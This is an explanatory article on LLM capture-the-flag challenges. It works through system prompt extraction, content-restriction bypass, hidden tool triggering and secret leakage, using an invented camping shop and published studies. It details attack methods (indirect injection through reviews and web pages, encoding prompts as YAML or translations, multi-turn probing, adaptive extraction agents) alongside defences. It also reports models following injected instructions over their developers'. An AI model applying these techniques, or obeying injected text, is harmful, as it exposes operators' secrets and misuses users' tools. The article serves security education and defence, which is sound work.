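# Common capture-the-flag scenarios in LLM security: system prompt extraction, content-restriction bypass, hidden tool triggering and secret leakage

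## What language-model CTF challenges are and the four goals they set

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which organisers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and players earn points by finding the weakness and submitting the flag. Since 2023 the target has often been a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in reply to text, which players attack by sending it messages. Players commonly have one of four goals: to recover the hidden instructions that a developer gave the model, to make the model break a rule about what it may say, to trigger a tool that users should not be able to reach, or to obtain a secret that the model is meant to protect. Each goal has a counterpart in commercial products, where a model may hold a company's instructions, search its files and issue its refunds.

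### From hacking contests to language models

The first widely recognised security CTF took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. Attack-only, or jeopardy-style, contests offer stand-alone puzzles in fields such as cryptography or web security, and teams earn points by submitting the right flag to a server. In attack-and-defence contests, every team runs the same vulnerable services, patches its own copy and attacks the other teams' copies.

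A conventional CTF puzzle usually depends on a bug, and an input that exploits it tends to work every time. A language model guarding a password is vulnerable because it follows instructions in ordinary language. That ability makes it useful, but it also lets an attacker supply an instruction that the developer did not want it to follow. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) therefore describes such weaknesses as insecure features rather than bugs to patch. Results also vary between runs because models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same message may fail four times and succeed on the fifth.

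In the 2023 HackAPrompt competition, players attacked three models, all long obsolete. Tensor Trust, an online game whose players wrote both the defences and the attacks, brought the attack-and-defence format to language models, as did a 2024 competition at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players only attack. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) attacked 363 models for *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They count between two and ten models in each of five earlier studies of this kind.

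Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave each model a system prompt, meaning the developer's instructions, which precede the conversation and which users normally do not see. The prompt contained a random 16-character flag and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to talk the model into printing the flag, and only an exact match in a reply counted as a capture. The agent captured the flag from 296 of the 363 models. An exact match is clear evidence of a capture, but it shows only that the model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once. As Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model would consistently leak meaningful data, such as a database password.

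Many games add levels. Bazinska and colleagues collected their data from a trial of Gandalf Agent Breaker, a version of Lakera's game with ten invented applications. The game randomly assigned each of 947 players one of seven models. After every attempt, the player saw the application's response and a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 75 opened the next level. The resulting benchmark, b3, has three levels for each application. The first uses a system prompt with minimal security instructions. The second uses a more elaborate prompt and, where it fits, more harmless data around the attack. The third uses the minimal prompt again and adds a second call to the same model to act as a judge.

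Players submitted 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 (under 6%) met the threshold for success. That percentage counts every attempt, including early failures, and players could try as often as they liked. Attack success rate, the usual measure in this field, can mean either the share of attempts that reach the goal or the share of attackers who reach it within a stated number of attempts. The second rate can be high even when the first is very low, because attackers can try repeatedly.

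### How an application assembles what the model reads

Larkfield is an invented online camping shop with a chat assistant on its website. The system prompt restricts the assistant to products, orders and deliveries. It also contains a discount code, TENT-4417, which the assistant may reveal only to customers whose parcel has gone missing. The assistant has a tool for looking up orders and another for searching customer reviews, which it uses to answer product questions. Anyone with an account can write a review. The assistant also has a third tool, `refund_order`, which the shop's staff use and which does not appear on any customer page.

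Suppose a customer asks whether a tent keeps out heavy rain. The shop's software starts with the system prompt, adds the tool definitions (each tool's name, description and input schema), and then adds the customer's message. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools*, the company's API combines the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into a single system prompt. On such a service, the definition of `refund_order` is in the same block of text as the discount code.

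The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software executes. In this case, the request is to search the reviews for the tent's name and "rain". The software runs the search, appends the three best matches as a tool result, and sends the model everything again, from the system prompt through the third review. The model then writes its reply. Fetching relevant documents and adding them before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation.

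A model's context is all the text it receives for one response. Bazinska and colleagues treat every call to the model as stateless, so the model appears to remember an earlier message only because software put that message back into the context. They therefore define an LLM vulnerability as one that lets an attacker with partial control over the context manipulate the model's output or alter what the application does next. At Larkfield, the shop writes the system prompt and the tool definitions, the customer writes the message, and strangers write the reviews.

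The model receives all of this, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes, as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Special markers divide the stream into roles such as system, user and tool, but the markers are tokens too. Conventional software can pass a customer's input to a database in a separate slot, where the database will never execute it as a command, but a language model has no such slot. Its tendency to treat text after a system marker as orders and text after a tool marker as information comes only from training, which is why Zoppi Serpa and colleagues call role labels conventions.

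### Injection and the instruction hierarchy

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its developer's or user's. Direct injection arrives in the attacker's own message to the model, as when a Larkfield customer types a message meant to extract the discount code. Indirect injection arrives in other content the model reads. For example, a reviewer might add a line addressed to the assistant to an otherwise honest review of tent pegs, and that line would enter the context of every later customer whose question retrieves the review. The two types differ only in the channel used, so a request wrapped in a story or translated into French is still direct if the attacker sends it as a user.

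A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its provider's safety policy forbids. Getting Larkfield's assistant to write a sonnet about lighthouses is not a jailbreak, because it breaks the shop's topic rule but no policy of the company that made the model. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues class jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, while Ye and colleagues consider jailbreaking in chat the broader category, only part of which counts as injection.

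Developers usually defend against injection by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool results and retrieved text. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony message format lists five ranks: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Under such a ranking, Larkfield's topic rule takes priority over a customer's request for a sonnet, and the customer's question about rain takes priority over anything a reviewer wrote to the assistant. In direct injection, an attacker tries to get the model to follow a user message over the system instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker tries to get it to follow a tool result over the user's message. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) has a separate track for each. In one example from the indirect track, a user asks for the latest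 emails, and the tool result contains a conflicting instruction along with the emails.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the ranking has only a shallow effect on how models process text. Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With correct markers, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, those passages still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%, which means the style of the text outweighed its label.

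Confusion about roles also bears on attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. That correlation could have other causes. Stronger evidence comes from a different experiment, in which Ye and colleagues reworded attack texts to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

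Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied only models' behaviour. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as five different ways to capitalise the same field names. The instructions came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In one trial, Qwen3-8B adopted the style from the tool result, the source that the hierarchy ranks last. Across nearly 1.9 million scored replies, when a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to respect the hierarchy, followed the policy in most cases when they acted at all.

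Position alone had a large effect. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed a policy less often when it was in the real system role than when it was labelled text in a user message. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared for every model and setting. By a keyword count, at most 3% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict flagged it or hedged.

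The trials used bland instructions and involved no attacker. They tested open-weight models of up to 122 billion parameters, so the percentages don't indicate how the strongest commercial systems would perform. They do show that putting an instruction in the system role does not guarantee that a model will follow it, and that the role's effectiveness depends a good deal on which developer made the model.

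### The four goals at one shop

Larkfield's assistant has a target for each of the four goals. To extract the system prompt, an attacker must obtain the wording of the shop's instructions. To bypass the content restriction, they must get the assistant to write the lighthouse sonnet or anything else off-topic. To trigger the hidden tool, they must get the model to emit a call to `refund_order` for an order that does not qualify, regardless of what the assistant writes in the chat. To leak the secret, they must get a reply that reveals TENT-4417 itself, not just the gist of it.

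The common vocabulary for the corresponding risk in deployed products comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list for LLM applications in August. A separate list covers agentic applications, which are systems that plan and act through tools. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced that list in December 2025 and also mentions FinBot, a CTF platform that OWASP uses for teaching. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor.

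| Goal | Protected asset | What the attacker must control | Feedback the attacker gets | How the game checks a win | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the system prompt | The developer's hidden instructions | Own messages | The reply, though a convincing invention looks much like a true copy | Software measures how much of the real prompt appears in the reply | LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure; no close agentic entry |
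| Break a content restriction | A rule about what the model may say | Own messages, or text the model reads | The reply: a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance | A word list, a classifier or a second model rates the reply | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection; ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack if an agent's task changes |
| Trigger a hidden tool | An action closed to the user | Own messages, or text the model reads | Often little: a confirmation, an error or a visible effect | Software inspects the tool call and its inputs | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency; ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
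| Obtain a guarded secret | A particular string or record in reach of the model | Own messages, or text the model reads plus a route for the data to travel out | The reply, or data arriving at a place the attacker can watch | Exact match with the flag | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse if the secret is a credential |

The OWASP categories in the last column match the four goals only loosely, because OWASP sorts risks to an application and CTF organisers sort things to steal or break. Two matches are fairly close. Hidden Context Exposure covers system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas and policy text, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes excessive agency as the weakness that lets a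 model's unexpected or manipulated output cause a damaging action, which is close to what a hidden-tool challenge tests. The agentic entry beside it covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Prompt injection fits less well because it is a method that can serve all four goals. It is listed beside content-restriction bypass only because neither OWASP list has an entry for forbidden output as such.

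OWASP's risk numbers change between editions, so references to them should include the year. In the 2025 edition, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues still cite, LLM07 was System Prompt Leakage. That category has since been replaced by a broader one, numbered LLM08, and LLM07 is now Misinformation. Excessive Agency has moved from LLM06 to LLM03. A CTF write-up that tags a challenge "LLM07" without a date could therefore mean either of two unrelated risks.

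Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to a set of 7,714 recorded incidents, and that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but databases may also file many cases under the resulting leak instead of the injection that began it.

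The feedback column matters more to a player than any of this, because attackers improve by trial and error. A customer who tries to get the discount code sees at once whether the reply contains something like a code, and can adjust the next message. An attacker who plants a review may see nothing, because the answer goes to somebody else. Games often give more feedback than a real shop would. Gandalf Agent Breaker, for example, scores each attempt out of 100, so a player can tell when a failed attack came close.

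### Where the goals run together

The four goals are convenient for organisers, but an attack can involve more than one of them. The b3 benchmark instead classifies attacks by whether they reach the model directly or through content it reads, and by whether they affect its written reply, its tool calls or both. The grid below shows the six resulting task types, with examples from Larkfield.

| | Written reply | Tool call | Both |
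|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct instruction override: a customer gets the sonnet | Direct tool invocation: a customer gets an undue refund | Direct context extraction: a customer gets the system prompt, the list of tools or the discount code |
| Indirect | Indirect instruction override: a review makes the assistant recommend a fake payment page | Indirect tool invocation: a review sets off a refund | Denial of AI service: a review makes the assistant talk about nothing but tent pegs |

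Direct context extraction covers system prompt extraction, secret leakage and the first half of hidden tool triggering, which is finding out about the tool. In one of b3's ten applications, the attacker must recover a cycling coach's confidential system prompt. In another, the attacker must get the names and descriptions of all the tools a shopping agent has for orders, discounts and refunds. Bazinska and colleagues classify both as direct context extraction because in both the attacker wants the model to repeat part of its own context. At Larkfield, a full copy of the model's context would contain the topic rule, the code TENT-4417 and the definition of `refund_order`. That one leak would achieve the system prompt and secret goals and show the player which tool to trigger. A player who extracted only the code would learn nothing about the refund tool.

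The classification of data theft also depends on the attack's route. In another b3 application, a desktop assistant, the attacker places the attack in the description of a third-party weather tool and wins if the model copies the user's chat history into an input field of a tool call. This leaks private data, but b3 classifies it as indirect tool invocation because its grid has no cell for indirect context extraction. A developer who picks a model for its good record on direct extraction may therefore know little about how well it resists theft by this route. Bazinska and colleagues found that the best and worst models differed from one task type to another.

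Instruction override covers much more than bypassing content restrictions. b3's examples of the indirect form include a phishing link in a travel plan, malicious code in a code review and a favourable verdict on a dubious investment. None of these has to break a rule about what the model may say, and none is among the four usual CTF goals. Only one of the ten applications, a mental-health chatbot that players had to make swear, tests a content policy in the ordinary sense.

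Extracting hidden context is often the first step in a longer attack. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list treats exposed context mainly as something that makes other attacks more effective, because an attacker who knows the rules and tool schemas can aim an injection more easily and see what there is to misuse. The system prompt is a natural place to start for an attacker who knows only the application's chat box.

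## Extracting the system prompt

To extract a system prompt, an attacker has to get the model to treat its instructions as text to copy, translate or reformat, and then check whether the output is the real prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues could check their captures because they had planted the flag themselves. Someone probing Larkfield's assistant has no copy of the shop's prompt to compare against, and language models are good at writing convincing fake ones. The best-known early cases date from 2023. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers that year extracted the full prompts of Snapchat's My AI and Microsoft's Bing Chat, including Bing Chat's hidden codename, Sydney.

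### Getting the model to repeat its instructions

The simplest method is to ask the model for its system prompt. The prompt is already in the context, and repeating or summarising text from the context is an ordinary task. Unless the developer has forbidden disclosure or training discourages it, the model will probably handle this request like any other.

One large test of plain requests used custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build by writing instructions and attaching files, then publish in OpenAI's store. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, took a random 5% sample of a dataset of 349,000 GPTs and found 14,904 still accessible. Their software opened GPTs in a browser and sent each the same request for its instructions. The abstract gives a leakage rate of 92.20%, and the counts by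 category add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,650 GPTs, or 92.9%. The rate is therefore well supported, but it covers far fewer than the 14,904 accessible GPTs, largely because the researchers tested only 200 from each of two categories, "other" and uncategorised.

The researchers recorded whether each reply was a leak, but the paper doesn't describe checking the replies against the creators' real instructions, so some of the 4,318 could be invented. A large error is unlikely, because an earlier study that Ogundoyin and colleagues cite retrieved the configurations of more than 7,000 GPTs and reported a leakage rate of nearly 90%. All of the GPTs date from November 2023 to January 2024. The same request failed on eight OpenAI models without customisation. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that customisation weakens protection, but those models carry OpenAI's own instructions instead of a store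 creator's, so the comparison changes both the customisation and who wrote the instructions.

A model that has learned to refuse requests for its system prompt may still reveal it when asked to translate the text into Finnish or format it as a configuration file. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) isolated this effect in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that withstood direct requests. When they asked for the prompts in YAML, a common format for configuration files, GPT-4.1-mini leaked from 95.7% of them, Llama-3-8B from 89.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 60.9%. Asking GPT-4.1-mini for Morse code worked only 6.5% of the time. Sahu and colleagues think models treat a configuration file as a natural way to write instructions down. The model that judged the replies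 counted fragments and paraphrases as leaks, so full recovery was presumably rarer.

Multi-turn accumulation exploits defences that check each message separately, and the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said. A Larkfield customer might ask what the assistant can help with, then which subjects it must decline, then how it decides that a parcel has gone missing. Each answer is reasonable customer service, but together they describe most of the prompt.

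Automated search relies on the fact that attempts are cheap and every reply carries information. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Running the whole set against one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. Later systems learn from failures. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an attacker called JustAsk from a coding agent, to which they gave 14 single-message techniques and 14 multi-turn patterns. The techniques are fixed, and the agent learns which of them to use on each target. It ranks them by this formula:

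score = average success so far + √2 × √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of attempts, and n is the number made with the technique being scored. The second term is a bonus for techniques that have had few tries. After ten attempts, a technique that succeeded three times out of five scores 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56. One that failed on its only try scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent tries it again.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

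Zhang and colleagues proposed checking whether many differently worded requests produce the same text. If they do, the model is probably copying from its context, because independent inventions would differ. The researchers trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each extraction contained, based on the other extractions of the same prompt. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the models tested, and about 80% of the time for the weakest, Alpaca-7B. For commercial chatbots, where the true prompt was usually unknown, the researchers asked for the prompt in several languages, translated the results back into English and compared them.

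Agreement is good evidence against random invention but weaker evidence against an error the model makes every time, which matters for the JustAsk results.

### Scoring a recovery

When researchers do have the true prompt, they can score an extraction in several ways. The strictest is exact match, which Zhang and colleagues define sentence by sentence: every sentence of the true prompt must appear word for word somewhere in the extracted text. A more forgiving score is the share of the true prompt recovered. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

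share recovered = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the true prompt

Zhang and colleagues count an extraction as an approximate match if it recovers at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order. This example counts words instead, for simplicity. Suppose a shorter version of Larkfield's prompt had 20 words: "Answer only questions about products, orders and deliveries. Never mention refunds before the customer does. Keep replies under eighty words." An attacker obtains: "Answer questions about products, orders and deliveries. Never mention refunds before the customer asks. Keep replies short." The texts share seven words in order from the first sentence, six from the second and two from the third. The attacker has recovered 15 of the 20 words, or 75%, so the extraction fails both tests even though the attacker now knows nearly everything useful in the prompt.

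Two other extractions of the same prompt show how the score can mislead.

| Extracted text | Exact match | Share recovered | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true prompt with "Never" changed to "Always" | No | 19/20 = 95% | The refund rule, backwards |
| "Stick to goods, purchases and shipping. Leave money back to the shopper to raise. Be brief." | No | 2/20 = 10% | Nearly all of it |

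Semantic similarity is meant to catch paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. However, two texts on the same subject score fairly high even if they share no details.

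*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a keyword score, the share of a prompt's important terms, such as those for its role, operations and constraints, that appear in the extraction. This score can differ widely from the similarity score. In the paper's tests, PRSA, an older method that reconstructs a prompt from the model's ordinary replies, reached an average similarity of 62.57 out of 100 but recovered only 4.79% of the keywords. A similarity of about 60 can therefore mean that the attacker knows little beyond what the application is for.

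### What JustAsk recovered

In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface, with up to 20 attempts per model. They report 100% success, where success means a consistency score of at least 0.7. The score averages the similarity between repeated extractions with one technique and the similarity between extractions with different techniques. The success rate falls to 73.2% at a threshold of 0.80 and to 46.3% at 0.85. The researchers graded only one recovery, from xAI's Grok, as verbatim. They graded 29% as detailed paraphrases and 68% as containing little more than the model's identity and general commitments to be helpful, honest and harmless.

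Many of that 68% may not be recovered prompts. A model called through an API, with no application around it, may have few hidden instructions or none, and its training can still lead it to describe itself in much the same way every time. In the paper's worked example, two generic self-descriptions have a similarity of 0.891, well above the threshold. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, and six of them never gave the right one, so a model can evidently be consistent and wrong. Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, but they could measure it only where they had the true prompt.

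The tests against known prompts are better evidence. JustAsk's version of the Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI publishes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its main instructions in response to a plain request, then extracted those of its subagents, the helper agents it gives parts of a job to. For one subagent, the result had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered by decompiling the software.

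JustAsk was also tested on five production assistants, two of which have published source code that contains the prompt. It scored 0.872 on Google's command-line coding tool, Gemini CLI, and 0.671 on OpenAI's, Codex CLI. Adding templates from Raccoon, an earlier attack collection, raised the Gemini CLI score to 0.919 but did not change the Codex CLI score, which is in the range where PRSA's extractions had few specifics. JustAsk scored between 0.621 and 0.680 on three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity and GitHub's Copilot CLI, but there is no published source code to check those results against.

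A single request inviting the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough to extract the system prompt from 33 of the 41 models. The other eight, mostly from the GPT family, needed several turns. Zheng and colleagues also compared attackers on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt. With three attempts, an agent that made plain requests scored 0.801, while the full JustAsk system scored 0.756. With ten attempts, the plain agent's score was unchanged and JustAsk's rose to 0.889. Adaptive search helps when the attacker can make more attempts or the target resists, but a player facing an easy level may do better with a plain request.

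### Agents that show only their actions

A system prompt can be harder to extract from an agent that operates a phone or browser than from a chatbot, which shows the attacker its full reply. The agent may show only its taps, clicks and typed text, while the software discards the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues studied such agents in November 2026 and found that an existing attack became less accurate as prompts grew longer and as the software hid more of the output.

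The ExtraHerO method starts from a template of what an agent's prompt usually contains, such as a role, tools, a sequence of steps and an output format. It recovers one part at a time and uses the parts it already has to make the next request look like a continuation. After each reply, a second model lists what is still missing, and a third writes the next query. The attack stops when replies contain no new words and the list of gaps has stopped changing. If new words keep appearing while the list of gaps stays the same, ExtraHerO treats the replies as fabricated and starts again from another angle.

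For the chatbot tests, the researchers installed 150 system prompts in GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The prompts ranged from personas of about 100 tokens to production prompts of more than 4,000. ExtraHerO averaged 75.07 for similarity and recovered 30.89% of the keywords, compared with 62.57 and 19.96% for the best older method on each measure. The keyword figure had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so ExtraHerO recovered nearly all of some prompts and very little of others.

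Tests on six agents for phones, browsers and desktop computers used indirect injection. The attack appeared as visible text on a web page, and the agent leaked its prompt by typing it. Similarity was between 78 and 87 for every agent, but keyword recovery ranged from 4.00% for SeeAct, whose prompt has very long tool descriptions, to 76.92% for MobileAgent. Most older methods recovered no keywords from most agents.

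Li and colleagues also tested whether a stolen prompt helps with further attacks. On the chatbot, a standard injection succeeded 13.33% of the time without the prompt and 76.67% of the time with ExtraHerO's version of it. But the two injections also differed in wording, and the success rate was still 40.67% with output from another method that had recovered only 0.34% of the keywords. A good part of the gain therefore probably came from the new wording or the extra text rather than from knowledge of the prompt.

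### Defences for the prompt itself

The simplest defence is a sentence that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues found that such a sentence reduced average similarity by only 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, across four models that were at the frontier in early 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, similarity rose slightly. A longer defensive prompt that described the whole catalogue of attacks reduced the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

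Li and colleagues found a larger effect with a similar sentence. ExtraHerO's keyword recovery fell from 49.90% to 14.60%, while its similarity fell only from 81.41 to 72.64. (Its undefended scores were higher here than in the main comparison.) The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem, because similarity barely changed in both. The keyword score suggests that the model still revealed the gist but withheld most of the specifics. The sentence therefore gives some protection to exact rules but does very little to hide what the application does. Li and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably recover more.

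To harden a prompt against encodings, developers tell the model that a reformatted secret is still a secret. Sahu and colleagues had another model rewrite their prompts to explicitly forbid partial disclosure, trigger a refusal when asked to transform protected text, and rank confidentiality above formatting requests. Leakage through YAML fell from 60.9% to 4.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 95.7% to 63.0% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 89.1% to 54.3% on Llama-3-8B. Developers would have to measure the benefit on their own model.

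A protective suffix is a short text at the end of the system prompt, where models tend to give instructions more weight. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate suffixes. Software tests each one against 50 attacks and a set of ordinary questions, and the model uses the scores to write better candidates. The search minimises leakage while keeping the answers to ordinary questions close to their original quality. Jawad and Brunel then tested the result on attacks not used in the search. The figures below are for GPT-4.1-mini with application-style prompts and the Raccoon collection of 59 attacks. A second model judged whether each reply conveyed the meaning of the system prompt.

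| Defence | Average success of the attacks | When the attacks also ask for another language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% |
| Sentence forbidding disclosure | 51% | not tested |
| Decoy prompt placed first | 41% | not tested |
| Output filter that blocks any five consecutive words of the prompt | 3% | 48% |
| Optimised suffix | 5% | 6% |

The filter is slightly better than the suffix until the attacker asks for a translation, which has no five words in common with the original. The suffix still works then because it changes what the model does instead of checking the wording afterwards. The 5% is an average over 59 attacks, so someone who can try all of them has better odds. Jawad and Brunel leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

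Leak detection across a conversation is aimed at those attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes AdvGuard, which first screens each message for obvious extraction attempts. It then links each message to the most similar earlier one and classifies the pattern of links, since an attacker who keeps rewording one request produces a different pattern from a customer who asks follow-up questions. AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. Against two automated attackers that adjusted to its responses, full leaks occurred at most 1% of the time and partial leaks at most 9%.

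These are the strongest results of any defence here, and this is the only test here in which the attacker adapted to a defence that monitors the whole conversation. But AdvGuard monitors only users' messages. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, and attacks that arrive through documents and tools, which would include the web pages that Li and colleagues used. Other researchers replace the prompt with an optimised substitute or encode it as vectors inside the model. The vector method requires access to the model's internals, which most developers who rent a model do not have.

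### What a prompt discloses, and whether it should be secret

Collections of product system prompts are easy to find on GitHub. Li and colleagues drew on three, and OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* lists one of them, leaked-system-prompts, among its references. As usual, the entries may not be authentic, but this hardly affects Li and colleagues' test because they installed the prompts themselves and knew exactly what the attack should recover.

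A system prompt can reveal how an application works, which tools it has, what it filters and what permissions each role has. OWASP's examples include a bank's daily transaction limit and the type of database behind a tool, which an attacker can use to choose what kind of database attack to try. The instructions that Zheng and colleagues recovered from Claude Code included a read-only rule for the file-exploring subagent, restrictions on changes to shared code, and a policy of helping with authorised security tests and CTF challenges.

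Many researchers regard prompts as valuable property. Zhang and colleagues point out that a product may consist of a public model plus a good prompt, so anyone who obtains the prompt can more or less copy the product. They also note that people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces, which Jawad and Brunel say gives attackers a financial motive. On this view, extraction is a loss even if the prompt contains no password and the attacker never uses it.

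OWASP, by contrast, says developers should neither treat the system prompt as a secret nor use it as a security control. In its view, passwords should never be in the prompt, and ordinary software should enforce rules such as spending limits, because users who learn a limit from a leaked prompt can talk a model past it. OWASP also argues that attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application. The experiments only partly support this, since PRSA and similar methods, which infer a prompt from ordinary replies, recovered the general subject but hardly any of the specifics.

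Some companies no longer keep their system prompts secret, at least for certain products. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and Zheng and colleagues count Grok's recital of it as a design choice, not a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues checked an extraction against a Claude 3 prompt that had been public since March 2024. Anyone can read the prompts of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI in their source code.

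For security, OWASP has the better case, because no defence in these studies reduced leakage to zero across all the attacks and models tested, and a developer cannot recall a prompt once somebody has posted it. The property argument is still a reason to make copying slower. It is strongest for rules that only a model can apply, such as how to recognise a customer who is lying about a missing parcel. Larkfield cannot move that judgement into ordinary software, and a dishonest customer would gain from reading the rule. The shop could publish its rule about camping topics without harm, but it should keep the discount code out of the prompt.

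## Getting a model to break its content restrictions

An attacker who wants a sonnet about lighthouses from Larkfield's assistant has no secret to uncover, since the rule against it is known. The attacker could also write the poem unaided, so the only obstacle is the refusal. Success is harder to check than in a flag challenge, because a reply may refuse, comply only partly, or run to a thousand words without containing what the attacker asked for. Contestants still do well at this sort of task. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that more of them succeeded at manipulating a model's output (82.5%) than at extracting data (74.6%).

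### Three kinds of restriction

A topic or business rule, such as the one forbidding the sonnet, is a sentence in the system prompt. The same model would write the poem under a different system prompt, so the attacker only has to overcome the instruction hierarchy, not a safety policy.

A provider trains its model to follow a safety policy, so the model refuses certain requests even without a system prompt. To bypass this policy, an attacker has to find an input that the training did not cover, or one that makes answering more likely than refusing.

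The third kind of restriction is a filter outside the model that checks the request, the reply or both. The attacker then has to get past both the model and the filter. A story that gets the model to answer may still be blocked by a filter that looks for certain words, and a disguised spelling that passes the filter is useless if the model refuses. The type of restriction also determines who can fix it. The shop can quickly rewrite its topic rule, but only the provider can retrain the model.

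### Harmless phrases as targets

Challenge designers need a target that software can check and that does no damage when a player hits it. The HackAPrompt competition, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), used the phrase "I have been PWNED" for both reasons. Each of the ten challenges inserted the player's text into a prompt that gave the model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. The player had to make the model output the phrase or, in some challenges, a hidden key. Harder challenges blocked certain words or put a backslash before every character the player typed. Shorter attacks earned more points, and a win against ChatGPT counted double because trials had shown it was the hardest of the three models to trick.

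More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts. Within a few days they had solved nine of the ten challenges. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. In the practice area, 7.7% of 560,161 attempts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts submitted to the leaderboard. This is presumably because players mostly submitted attacks that had already worked.

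ChatGPT often printed the target phrase and then kept writing, which exact matching counted as a failure even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions. One team got around this by padding the input until the model had room for only a few more tokens. Leaderboard scores jumped, but the trick worked more by satisfying the scoring rule than by getting past any defence.

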